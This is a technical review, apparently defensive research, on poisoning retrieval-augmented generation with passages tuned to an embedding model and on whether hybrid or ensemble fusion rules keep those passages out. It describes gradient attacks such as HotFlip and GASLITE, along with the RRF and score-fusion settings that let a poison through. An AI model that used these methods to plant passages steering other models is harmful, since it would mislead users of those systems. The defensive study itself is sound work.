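# Hybrid and ensemble retrieval as a defense against poisoned passages tuned to one embedding model

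## How retrievers are poisoned and why combining them might help

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with passages from an outside collection when it answers a question. A retriever ranks the passages for the user's query and returns the top k, which are included in the language model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and their system joined the retrieved text to the query before generating an answer. They could update the system's knowledge without retraining it by swapping the collection for another.

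That convenience also helps attackers, because many collections take in text from people the operator does not know, such as wiki editors, forum users, and customers who file support tickets. Anyone who gets a passage into the top k can add text to the language model's input without altering the model. A passage that an attacker adds for this purpose is called a poison, and the attacker can tune its wording to the specific embedding model that ranks the passages.

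Hybrid retrieval merges a keyword ranking with an embedding model's ranking, and ensemble retrieval merges the rankings of several embedding models. Engineers usually merge rankings to improve search results. Whether merging also keeps out poisoned passages depends on how each ranker computes its scores.

### Two ways to score a passage

A dense retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and ranks passages by how well their vectors agree with the query's. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used. They defined the similarity of a query $q$ and a passage $p$ as a dot product:

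$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Here $E_Q$ and $E_P$ are neural networks that each turn a piece of text into a vector of 768 numbers. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so the operator can compute all the passage vectors in advance and then find the k best matches for each query. Some models instead use cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one.

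BM25 works on words. For a query $q$ and a passage $d$, the standard form in Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a textbook page, is

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\mathrm{tf}_{td}}{k_1\left((1-b)+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{\mathrm{ave}}}\right)+\mathrm{tf}_{td}}$$

The sum runs over the words of the query, so a passage that contains none of them scores zero. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, where $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $\mathrm{df}_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$. With natural logarithms, a word found in one passage out of a thousand has a weight of 6.9, and a word found in half the passages has a weight of 0.7.

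The fraction accounts for term frequency, $\mathrm{tf}_{td}$, the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The parameter $k_1$ sets how quickly further occurrences stop raising the score. At zero, only the word's presence counts, and at very large values the score grows in proportion to the raw count. Stanford NLP suggests a value between 1.2 and 2 when there is no tuning data. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, two give 1.38, and ten give 1.96, and the factor stays below 2.2 however often the word is repeated. The parameter $b$, usually 0.75, sets how strongly the score is corrected for the passage's length $L_d$ relative to the average $L_{\mathrm{ave}}$. With these values, a single occurrence in a passage twice the average length gives a factor of 0.71 instead of 1.

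Karpukhin and colleagues give the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" as an example of how embedding models and BM25 differ. The passage with the answer describes an actor who played "the villain Sauron". An embedding model can place "bad guy" near "villain". BM25 doesn't count the synonym as a match, so the passage has no advantage over any other passage about the films.

The two rankers also fail on different questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found an answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions with their dense retriever and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, whose annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the dense retriever's 63.2%. Adding the two scores together raised the best SQuAD figure to 71.5% but lowered the best Natural Questions figure slightly, to 76.6%,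 so merging doesn't always improve accuracy. The defense, however, relies on the two rankers ranking poisoned passages differently, and they may well do so, since they already rank ordinary passages differently.

### What the attacker can do, and for which queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, describe a threat model that fits most of this literature. The attacker can add passages to the collection, typically a tiny share of the whole, and has the embedding model and its weights, which makes this a white-box attack. The attacker cannot change the user's query, the weights of any model or the existing passages, and in their version cannot read those passages either.

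The assumption is more realistic than it sounds, because many deployed systems run open models that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif count more than 300 million downloads for one small model, MiniLM-L6. If the target model is closed, an attacker can optimize against a similar model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result carries over. Thornton (2026) allows for either case in *Semantic Chameleon*, a study of hybrid retrieval as a defense, and likewise assumes that the attacker cannot change the language model, its instructions or the retrieval algorithm.

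A poisoned passage has to rank highly and carry the attacker's message. Ben-Tov and Sharif fix the message at the start of the passage and optimize only a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model takes as input) after it. Retrieval is not enough for the attack to succeed, because the language model may still ignore the message or refuse to act on it. The relevant measure for the retriever is the hit rate at k, which is the share of target queries for which a poisoned passage appears in the top k results.

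How hard it is to get a poisoned passage retrieved depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the queries. The attacker may target one query whose exact wording is known, or a topic, such as all questions about a certain public figure, with only a sample of those questions to work from. The most ambitious attacker targets unseen queries on any subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested all three cases on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. They compared their gradient-based attack, GASLITE, with the crude method of filling the passage with sample queries.

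| Attacker's goal | Poisons added | Hit rate at 10, repeating sample queries | Hit rate at 10, GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 31% to 96%, depending on the model | 100% on all nine models |
| A topic | 10 | Mostly fails, except on the Contriever model | Average above 50% on six of nine models |
| Unseen queries in general | 100 | 0% | 5% to 20% on most models |

These attacks target only dense retrievers, but the three goals matter just as much when the system also uses BM25. An attacker who knows the exact query knows which words BM25 will count. One who targets a topic can guess some of them, such as the public figure's name. One who targets unseen queries in general can guess little beyond "what", "who" and "is", which are so common that BM25 gives them almost no weight. A defense that works against poisons for unseen queries may therefore do much less against a poison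 for one known query, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's goal in that experiment.

### Replacing tokens along the gradient

The attack that started this line of work comes from Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They start from $m$ sample queries, $q_1$ to $q_m$, and look for the token sequence $a$ whose average similarity to them is highest:

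$$\max_{a}\;\frac{\mathrm{sim}(q_1,a)+\mathrm{sim}(q_2,a)+\dots+\mathrm{sim}(q_m,a)}{m}$$

Because the dot product is linear, a passage's average similarity to many queries equals its similarity to the average of their vectors. The attacker therefore has a single target point in the embedding space and can use any text whose vector scores well against it. One average is a poor target for a varied set of queries, so Zhong and colleagues group similar queries and make one poisoned passage per group.

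Finding the text is the hard part, since tokens are discrete and one cannot nudge a word by a small amount. Trying every substitution would be very expensive. With a vocabulary of some 30,000 tokens and a passage of 50, there are about 1.5 million single-token changes to test, each at the price of running the model. The shortcut comes from *HotFlip* (2017), a paper by Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues on fooling text classifiers. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the score fastest. If $e_t$ is the vector by which the model represents token $t$ at its input, then swapping $t$ for $t'$ changes the similarity by approximately

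$$(e_{t'} - e_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\mathrm{sim}(q,a)$$

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the gradient from one backward pass through the model is enough to estimate the effect of every possible word swap, whereas an exact search would need a forward pass for each. The estimate is rough because replacing a word is not a small change. The attack therefore uses it only to shortlist swaps, then measures the true similarity for each one, keeps the best and repeats.

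Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a closely related method, is known for producing strings that make chat models drop their safety training. It considers token swaps at all positions of the string at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE uses the same scheme, makes several substitutions per round, and checks that the optimized tokens survive conversion to ordinary text and back. This check is needed because an attacker can plant only text, not tokens. The earlier method lost much of its effect in the conversion, so some of the apparent robustness in earlier tests came from a weakness in the attack.

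Zhong and colleagues found large differences between models. A single poison tuned to Contriever, an embedding model that learned from unlabeled text, reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test questions from Natural Questions that the attack had not used. On the other four single-vector models they attacked, one poison reached the top 20 for at most 1% of questions, but 500 poisons did so for at least half of the questions on every model. Contriever ranks passages by dot product, which depends on the direction of a passage's vector and also grows with its length, and the poisons had unusually long vectors. When Zhong and colleagues capped vector length, the hit rate on Contriever dropped from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. At least in this case, the poisons ranked high mainly because of how Contriever scores vectors, and very little because of anything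 a reader would consider relevant.

The resulting text is mostly gibberish because the objective measures only similarity in the embedding space. No term in it favors grammar or the words of the query, so the search picks whatever token raises that similarity. Some traces of the subject survive. The poison that Zhong and colleagues print for a group of basketball questions includes "bulls" and "russell", a team and a player, but it shares only two words, "rookie" and "how", with the four sample questions beside it. Their poison for a group of questions about songs shares no words with its sample questions. When other examples do share words with their questions, they are often words like "what" and "is".

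Gibberish is also easy to spot. GPT-2, an early language model, separated these poisons from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly by how improbable their wording was. But an attacker can weaken this kind of filter by adding fluency to the objective. Ben-Tov and Sharif did so and kept most of their success after filtering. A second ranker might help because the passage would also have to look relevant by another measure, which fluency alone does not achieve.

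### Two claims behind the defense

The hope that combining retrievers will keep out poisoned passages rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a passage tuned to one embedding model will rank poorly with a different ranker. The second is that an attacker who knows about both rankers will find it hard to write a passage that ranks high with both.

A poisoned passage tuned to one embedding model should rank poorly under a second ranker if the attacker ignores that ranker or does not know of it. BM25 gives a low score to a string that contains few of the query's words, and those mostly common ones. The argument is less direct for a second embedding model. Two models trained on ordinary language must be roughly alike in how they interpret ordinary sentences, but nothing in their training makes them alike in how they represent meaningless strings. A poison that exploits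 one model's treatment of such strings therefore has no obvious reason to work on the other. This reasoning is weaker if the two models share a base network or training data. It is also weaker if the poison is fluent and on topic, because all rankers tend to score such passages similarly.

The claim about difficulty concerns joint optimization, in which the attacker tunes one poison for every ranker at once, and the evidence for it is weaker. The formulas for BM25 and embedding similarity don't inherently conflict, since a good honest answer scores well on both. BM25's formula is public, and the attacker needs only the right words to exploit it, not a gradient. When Ben-Tov and Sharif filled passages with a known query, similarity rose in the embedding models as well, so an attacker targeting a known query can improve a passage's score in both rankers with a single change.

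The passage also has room for those words. Zhong and colleagues got a hit rate of 81.6% with 20-token poisons and 79.2% with 100-token poisons against a version of Contriever further trained on search data, so an attacker could fill much of a longer passage with keywords and still have enough tokens left to steer the vector. Fixing part of the text can lower the hit rate, however. When the same group forced their poisons against Contriever to open with a conspiracy slogan, the hit rate with ten poisons fell from 98.1% to 59.6%. The slogan had nothing to do with the queries, so fixing the query's own words in place would probably reduce the hit rate less.

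BM25 is harder to poison when the attacker targets a broad set of queries. Zhong and colleagues attacked it directly, tuning poisons to whole groups of questions, which produced passages that repeated a single word such as "what" fifty times. None of them reached the top results for any test question. The $k_1$ parameter limits how much repetition can raise a passage's score, and the words that many questions share carry the least weight. This obstacle is specific to keyword scoring. Against an ensemble of embedding models, the attacker can sum the similarities and follow the combined gradient, and mainly needs access to the models or to good surrogates.

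Satisfying both rankers can be difficult only if poisons tuned to one tend to rank poorly with the other. If they routinely did well with both, an attacker would need no extra effort. But poor ranking alone doesn't establish that difficulty. A poison may fail against BM25 because its maker never tried to include the right words, which doesn't show what would happen if the maker tried. Thornton reports that poisons tuned to the embedding model alone failed against hybrid retrieval, while jointly optimized ones partly succeeded. Replaying old poisons against a new combination of rankers therefore tests only whether those poisons rank poorly. An operator who expects attackers to adapt needs evidence that satisfying both rankers is difficult.

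A poisoned passage that does badly with one ranker can still reach the merged top k, because some ways of combining rankings let a very high place in one list make up for a low place, or no place, in the other.

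## What a fusion rule demands of a poisoned passage

A fusion rule is the formula that merges several rankings or scores into one list. Most search products either add up credits based on each passage's rank or add up the scores themselves. In *The Fusion Tax*, a study of how often hybrid search hurts individual queries, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) surveyed product documentation in September 2026. They found that Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain recommend the rank-based rule or offer nothing else, while OpenSearch and Weaviate default to adding scores. Many operators will use whichever rule their software provides, and the two rules treat a poisoned passage quite differently.

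### Adding up ranks

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed the rank-based rule, usually shortened to RRF. Each ranking $r$ gives a passage $d$ a credit that depends only on its position $r(d)$, and the system sorts passages by their total:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+r(d)}$$

Reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60 gives a passage 1/61, or 0.0164, for ranking first in a list and 1/160, or 38% as much, for ranking hundredth. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot, and explain that the constant reduces the effect of "high rankings by outlier systems", which is the kind of ranking that a poisoned passage tuned to one embedding model produces.

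A poisoned passage that ranks first in the dense list but is absent from the BM25 list scores 1/61. A genuine passage, meaning one the attacker did not plant, scores $2/(60+r)$ if it ranks $r$ in both lists, which beats the poison whenever $r$ is 61 or less. A passage with different ranks in the two lists also wins if it is in the top 38 of one and anywhere in the top 100 of the other. Because the scores depend only on rank, an irrelevant passage that appears in both lists can outrank the poison too.

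A genuine passage that only one retriever found can't outscore the poison. At best it ranks first in BM25 and ties with the poison at 1/61. Protection therefore depends on how many genuine passages the two lists share. If the system returns ten passages and only six genuine ones rank high in both lists, the poison comes seventh or eighth and reaches the language model.

The depth of the lists limits how many passages they can share. The search system in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) fetches three times as many candidates from each retriever as it finally returns. To return five results, it fetches two lists of 15, and five genuine passages must appear in both to keep the poisoned passage out of the results. The experiments in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) fuse the top 100 from each retriever,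 which leaves much more room for overlap.

The subject matter also affects how far the retrievers agree. Chauhan and Agarwal counted the queries for which BM25 and a dense retriever each put at least one relevant passage in their top ten. The share ranged from 41.5% on FiQA, a set of financial questions, to 100% on TREC-COVID, a biomedical set with only 50 queries. This suggests that the same fusion rule could protect one collection much better than another, although the measure doesn't count shared passages. On 22.5% of the FiQA queries, only the dense retriever found a relevant passage in its top ten. For those queries, the right answer may rank high in one list and low or nowhere in the other, as the poison does, and a formula that uses only ranks cannot tell them apart.

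The bar also drops quickly if the poison gets any place in the BM25 list.

| Poison's place in the BM25 list (first in the dense list) | Poison's RRF score | Lowest rank, held in both lists, at which a genuine passage still wins |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.0164 | 61st |
| 100th | 0.0226 | 28th |
| 50th | 0.0255 | 18th |
| 10th | 0.0307 | 5th |
| 1st | 0.0328 | None |

At 100th place in the keyword list, the poisoned passage outscores every genuine passage that ranks 29th or lower in both lists. Even a marginal keyword match therefore helps the attacker a great deal.

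Some systems give a poison this help even when it matches no keywords. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) pools the candidates from both lists and fills in the missing ranks by ranking everything in the pool. If two lists of 100 share 50 passages, the pool holds 150, and a poison with no query words ranks 150th on the BM25 side instead of having no rank. That adds 1/210 to its score and moves the cut-off from 61st to 34th. Genuine passages missing from one list gain too, so the net loss of protection varies. The effect is small at the depth the paper used, 1,000 candidates per list.

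The constant matters more. With a constant $c$ in place of 60, a genuine passage beats a poison that is absent from BM25 if it ranks $c+1$ or better in both lists. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) describes a system that sets $c$ to zero to favor top-ranked passages. In such a system, the poison comes no lower than third, because only BM25's top-ranked passage can beat it and only a passage ranked second in both lists can tie with it.

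Tuning for accuracy can have nearly the same effect. Bruch and colleagues tuned a separate constant for each list, and one setting that did well on MS MARCO was 10 for BM25 and 4 for the dense retriever. It raised NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant passages near the top, from 0.425 to 0.451. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the embedding model had not been trained on, it lowered NDCG from 0.675 to 0.621. With these constants, a poison that is first in the dense list always reaches the top five, because at most four passages can outrank it.

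Raising the constant reduces retrieval quality less. In the pilot by Cormack and colleagues, which fused 30 versions of one search system, mean average precision was 0.2145 with the constant at 60, 0.2142 at 100 and 0.2098 at 500. At 500, a poisoned passage ranked first in the dense list and 100th in BM25 loses to any genuine passage in the top 46 of both lists, compared with the top 28 at the usual 60.

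### Adding up scores

The other common rule keeps the scores. Bruch and colleagues write it as

$$f(q,d)=\alpha\,\phi(s_{\text{dense}})+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(s_{\text{BM25}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the dense retriever and $\phi$ is a normalization that puts the two kinds of score on a common scale. The usual choice is min-max, which subtracts the lowest score among the candidates and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest, so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

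With a dense weight of 0.7, the value Chauhan and Agarwal used throughout, a poisoned passage with the top dense score and no BM25 score gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. A genuine passage with a dense score of 0.6 and a BM25 score of 0.8 gets 0.66 and ranks below the poisoned one, while a genuine passage with those scores reversed gets 0.74 and ranks above it. If its dense score is below 0.57, a genuine passage loses even with a perfect BM25 score. That threshold rises to 0.75 when the dense weight is 0.8, as in the main experiments of Bruch and colleagues. With equal weights, as in OpenSearch's default average, a genuine passage wins whenever its two scores add up to more than 1.

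Search quality and protection conflict here. Chauhan and Agarwal found that a dense weight of 0.7 was the best of their fusion methods on five of seven collections. The dense retriever was clearly stronger than BM25 on all five, and RRF gave worse results on them than the dense retriever alone. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) recommends against adding BM25 to the strongest dense models at all, because BM25 promotes irrelevant passages that share words with the query. As embedding models improve, operators who care only about accuracy will have less reason to keep BM25.

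Min-max normalization gives the poison another advantage, because the poison can set the top of the scale. Suppose the genuine candidates have cosine similarities between 0.60 and 0.80. Without a poison, the best of them gets a normalized score of 1. A poison with a similarity of 0.96 gets the 1 instead and widens the range from 0.20 to 0.36, so the best genuine passage drops to 0.56. With a dense weight of 0.7, that passage totals 0.69 even if its BM25 score is perfect. A poison that shares no word with the query totals 0.70 and beats every genuine passage in the collection. At this weight, such a poison ranks first whenever its lead over the best genuine candidate is more than three quarters of the spread among the genuine candidates.

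The outcome again depends on list depth. If the candidate list went down to a similarity of 0.50, the best genuine passage would get a normalized dense score of 0.65 and could reach a fused total of 0.76. A poisoned passage with an outlying score also disturbs the order of the genuine passages. Bruch and colleagues show that dividing by the range has the same effect as changing the weight on the raw scores, so stretching the dense range from 0.20 to 0.36 cuts the dense retriever's influence on the rest of the list by 44%.

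A variant that Bruch and colleagues prefer holds up better in this example. It replaces the lowest observed score with the lowest possible score, which is −1 for cosine similarity and 0 for BM25. The genuine candidates then get dense scores between 0.82 and 0.92 despite the poison. To outrank it, the best of them needs a BM25 score of only 0.19, and the worst needs 0.43. Bruch and colleagues chose the variant because its best weight changes little between datasets, not for security. If the operator then raises the dense weight to 0.8, the two required scores rise to 0.33 and 0.73, which removes part of the benefit.

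RRF is immune to this stretching. First place earns 1/61 whatever the margin, so once the poison ranks first, raising its similarity further gains the attacker nothing. Bruch and colleagues consider it a flaw that RRF ignores the distance between scores, because this discards information about relevance, but it helps against an outlying poison. However, RRF gives more credit to weak keyword matches. The hundredth BM25 candidate still earns 1/160 under RRF, whereas min-max over the top 100 gives it zero, so a poison that barely makes the keyword list gains nothing from it.

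### The price of a keyword match

A poison that contains the query's words can score well above the minimum needed to be retrieved. BM25 gives less credit for each repeat of a word, so the first occurrence adds the most to the score. With $k_1 = 1.2$, a poison of average length that includes each query word once gets 1 out of a possible 2.2 for each word, or about 45% of the maximum BM25 score. With $k_1 = 0.9$, the value used by Chauhan and Agarwal and also by Bruch and colleagues, the share is 53%.

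Genuine passages rarely come near the maximum score because their writers paraphrase and leave words out, which an attacker has no reason to do. For a query of five equally rare words, a poisoned passage that copies the query once scores 5 units, while a genuine passage that uses three of the words twice each scores 4.1.

In the score example, this reverses the result. In the variant that sets BM25's minimum at zero, the poison's keyword score is at least 0.45, because no candidate can exceed the maximum. Its total rises from 0.70 to at least 0.84. The genuine passage, which won with 0.74, now loses. With its dense score of 0.8, it would need a BM25 score above 0.92 to win.

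None of this requires access to a model. An attacker who targets a topic will have only some of the query's words, but those tend to be the ones with the most weight. If a query has one rare word of weight 6.9, such as a surname, and four common words of weight 0.7 each, a poisoned passage that contains only the surname gets 71% of the keyword score it would get by copying the whole query. The keyword side is a serious obstacle only to an attacker who cannot guess any of the rare words. Adding words might still lower the passage's dense similarity, but we can't calculate by how much from the fusion rule.

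### Agreement rules and union rules

An ensemble of embedding models has no keyword channel that an attacker could exploit so easily. Suppose a system fuses three models' rankings with RRF, and a poisoned passage ranks first in one list but is absent from the other two. It scores 1/61, so any genuine passage that ranks 61st or better in two lists beats it, as does any that appears in the top 100 of all three. A genuine passage can also gain from ranking well in any of three pairs of lists, whereas hybrid retrieval has only one pair.

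Genuine passages have a smaller margin if the poison has some success on the other models. If it ranks 100th in both of the other lists, it loses only to genuine passages that rank around 43rd or better in all three. If it ranks first in two lists and is missing from the third, the cut-off is 31st, and no passage that appears in only two lists can beat it.

RRF rewards agreement between lists but does not require it. CombMNZ, an older rule that Cormack and colleagues used for comparison, rewards it more. It multiplies the sum of a passage's scores by the number of lists that contain the passage. A poison with a score of 1 in a single list gets 1, while a genuine passage with 0.3 in each of two lists gets 1.2. But the multiplier also makes a low-scoring appearance in the second list more valuable. If the poison enters that list with a score of zero, its total doubles to 2, and a genuine passage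 needs scores that add up to more than 1 to outrank it.

CombMIN is the strictest rule of this family because it gives each passage the lowest of its scores. A poisoned passage that scores 1 with one retriever and 0 with another gets 0. CombMIN would also discard good answers that one retriever missed, and the resulting loss in ranking quality can be large. *Ranking-based Fusion Algorithms for Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC)* (2025) compares such rules at ranking labels for a text, which is a different task from passage search. In one set of results on the Amazon-13k dataset, CombMNZ had an NDCG@10 of 86.5 out of 100, and CombMIN had 71.2.

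A union rule takes the top few passages from each retriever and passes all of them on, which is a sensible way to avoid missing an answer. A poisoned passage then has to rank near the top for only one retriever, whichever is weakest, and every retriever the operator adds gives the attacker another chance. RRF with a constant of zero behaves almost the same way.

Suppose a poisoned passage has a 20% chance of fooling each of three models, independently. A union rule admits it 49% of the time, a rule that requires two models admits it 10% of the time, and a rule that requires all three admits it 0.8% of the time. If instead any passage that fools one model fools all of them, every rule admits it 20% of the time and the ensemble adds no protection. Real models will fall somewhere between these two cases.

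A failure can also reduce an agreement rule to a single ranker. In *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, the system falls back on BM25 alone when its external embedding service is down. This keeps the search running, but during the outage a passage stuffed with keywords only needs to rank well under BM25.

### Majority voting and web spam

The idea of using several rankers to resist manipulation is older than embedding search. In *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) looked for spam-resistant merging rules for metasearch engines, which combine the results of several web search engines. They argued for rules based on which of two pages most of the engines rank higher.

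Dwork and colleagues start from a principle that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1785, that a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way majority vote should come first. Under the extended version, if a majority of rankers places every page in group C above every page in group D, the combined ranking must also place all of C above all of D. They assume that the majority of search engines orders any two pages as a typical user would. A spam page that fools fewer than half of the engines then loses its two-way votes against good pages, and any rule that satisfies the extended principle ranks it below them.

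RRF does not satisfy the principle. Dwork and colleagues point out that no rule that gives each position a fixed weight and sorts by the result can satisfy it, and RRF, introduced eight years later, is such a rule. Suppose a genuine passage ranks 40th, 5th and 5th with three rankers, and a poison ranks 1st, 6th and 6th. Two of the three rankers prefer the genuine passage, but RRF ranks the poison higher, with a score of 0.047 against 0.041.

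The Kemeny ranking, which disagrees least with all the input lists, satisfies the principle but quickly becomes impractical to compute, even with only four lists. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose local Kemenization, a repair that takes little computation. It starts from any merged list and moves each page up past the one above it for as long as most of the input lists rank it higher. An operator could apply this step to the output of RRF.

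Replacing RRF with majority voting might reduce search quality only modestly. Cormack and colleagues compared RRF with Condorcet Fuse, which sorts documents by pairwise majority vote, and on one standard test collection RRF had a mean average precision of 0.369 against 0.365 for Condorcet Fuse. They suggest that RRF does better because one or two systems that rank a document highly can raise it a long way, while majority voting lets many weak preferences overrule a few strong ones. This is a drawback for ordinary search, but it can also block a poisoned passage tuned to one model, which depends on a strong preference from a single ranker.

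The guarantee can fail when lists are cut off at the top 100, because the repair procedure compares two passages using only the rankers whose lists contain both. If a poisoned passage appears in only one list, its comparisons depend entirely on the model it was tuned to fool. The operator can prevent this by treating every missing passage as ranked below the whole list, which Dwork and colleagues consider natural for lists of this kind.

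Their evidence on spam is thin, and they call it anecdotal themselves. They picked nine pages that they considered spam for three queries and reported where two of their methods placed them. One search engine had ranked one of these pages first, while three other engines had ranked it 17th, 19th and 84th. The two methods placed it 77th and 93rd. Nobody had designed these pages to beat a merged ranking. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) finds that the Kemeny consensus ranking is most fragile when items are nearly tied, and gives an example in which changing less than 5% of the distribution of rankings reverses more than half of the pairs in it.

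The assumption that most rankers are not fooled also rules out the most common form of hybrid retrieval, which combines one keyword ranking with one dense ranking. A poisoned passage that fools the dense retriever splits the vote one to one and leaves no majority. The argument needs at least three rankers, and with three it tolerates one fooled ranker. When most of them are fooled, Dwork and colleagues write, the result is "garbage in, garbage out". Three embedding models satisfy the assumption only if a passage tuned to one of them usually fails on the other two.

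## How often a poison tuned to one embedding model works on another

Researchers measure transfer by tuning poisons to one embedding model, adding them unchanged to a collection that a different model searches, and counting the queries for which a poison still reaches the top results. The gibberish that gradient attacks produce has had a success rate close to zero in almost every test. Passages made of words that matter to the query do somewhat better. Readable passages written for one known question can succeed without tuning to an embedding model.

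### Eight retrievers and each other's poisons

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues ran this test on eight models in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026). Two are small: BGE-M3 and a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO. The other six (Qwen3, Linq, GTE, ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed) compute their vectors with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

For each model and each of three question sets, Li and colleagues sorted the training queries into 10 or 50 groups. They then tuned one 50-token poison passage to each group with HotFlip, the token-swapping method that Zhong and colleagues had used. The collections hold 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. A test query counted as a hit if at least one poison appeared in its top 20 passages, and no test queries were used in the tuning. Every result is an average over five random seeds.

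The table gives the hit rate at 20, in percent, when poisons are tested on the model they were tuned to. The first figure in each cell is for 10 poisons and the second for 50.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 |
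| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 |
| DIVER | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Li and colleagues then took the 50 poisons made for each model and added them to the collections that the other seven models searched. The hit rate was below 1% for all 56 ordered pairs of models on all three question sets. They report this result in a sentence, without a table, so readers can't distinguish a pair at 0.9% from a pair at zero.

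The result is most convincing for Contriever. It returns a poisoned passage for 89% to 99% of queries when the collection contains 50 tuned to it, but for fewer than 1% when the 50 are tuned to any other model.

Many of the other pairs could hardly have shown transfer. Passages tuned to GTE don't work even on GTE, so their failure on other models is no evidence about transfer. On MS MARCO, four of the eight models return the 50 poisons tuned to them for less than 1% of queries. If we keep only the combinations of model pair and question set in which both models return their own poisons for more than 1% of queries, 84 of the 168 remain. Of these, 42 are on Natural Questions, 30 on HotpotQA and only 12 on MS MARCO.

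Even in those cases, the 1% bound is sometimes loose. DIVER returns poisons tuned to it for 8.4% of MS MARCO queries, so a transfer rate of 0.9% would be about a tenth of the direct attack's rate on DIVER, compared with about a hundredth on Contriever.

HotFlip poisons rarely transfer between Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed, even though both embedding models build on the Qwen3 language model and might therefore share weaknesses. On HotpotQA, Qwen3 returns poisons tuned to it for 11% of queries and ReasonEmbed does so for 24%, but poisons tuned to either model reach the other's top 20 for fewer than 1%.

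The test leaves out attackers who train a surrogate to imitate the target model and tune their poisons to the surrogate. Li and colleagues omitted these attacks because a poor surrogate would make the target look safer than it is, and good ones are expensive to train for models of this size. They expect such attacks could in principle come closer to white-box success. They also used only HotFlip, which swaps tokens one at a time, although the same group had published an attack in 2025 that searches the embedding space directly.

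### Earlier tests of the same attack

The low rates agree with what Zhong and colleagues found in 2023. Poisons transferred between closely related models, such as Contriever and the version of it further trained on MS MARCO, for fewer than 0.5% of queries. They found no transfer between different model families. They also ranked their 50 Contriever poisons with BM25, and no Natural Questions query returned any of them.

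Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the attack and tested transfer among seven models: the five single-vector models from the original paper, plus TAS-B and Dragon+. They made poisons with the original code and with their own faster version. Most of the transfer rates on Natural Questions were 0.0%, with small effects in a few cases, and they reached the same conclusion on MS MARCO.

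The older models in the reproduction test transfer between dot-product models, which the 2026 test could not. All seven rank by dot product, whereas in the 2026 test only Contriever does and the other seven use cosine similarity. A poison that succeeds on Contriever because its vector is long loses that advantage on a cosine model, so its failure there is unsurprising. In the reproduction, a long vector would have helped on every model, yet the poisons still failed to transfer.

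Zhong and colleagues reported that a single poison tuned to the further trained Contriever reached the top 20 for only 0.5% of Natural Questions queries. Li and colleagues ran the original code and got 48.4%. They suspect a typing error in the original paper, but Zhong and colleagues did not reply to them. With 50 poisons on MS MARCO, the original figure was 34.9% and the reproduced figure was 95.3%. The 2026 test found 89.3%, which is much closer to the reproduced figure. The further trained Contriever is therefore easy to attack directly, which makes its resistance to poisons from its parent model more informative than the original numbers suggested.

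### What a missed top 20 is worth in a merged list

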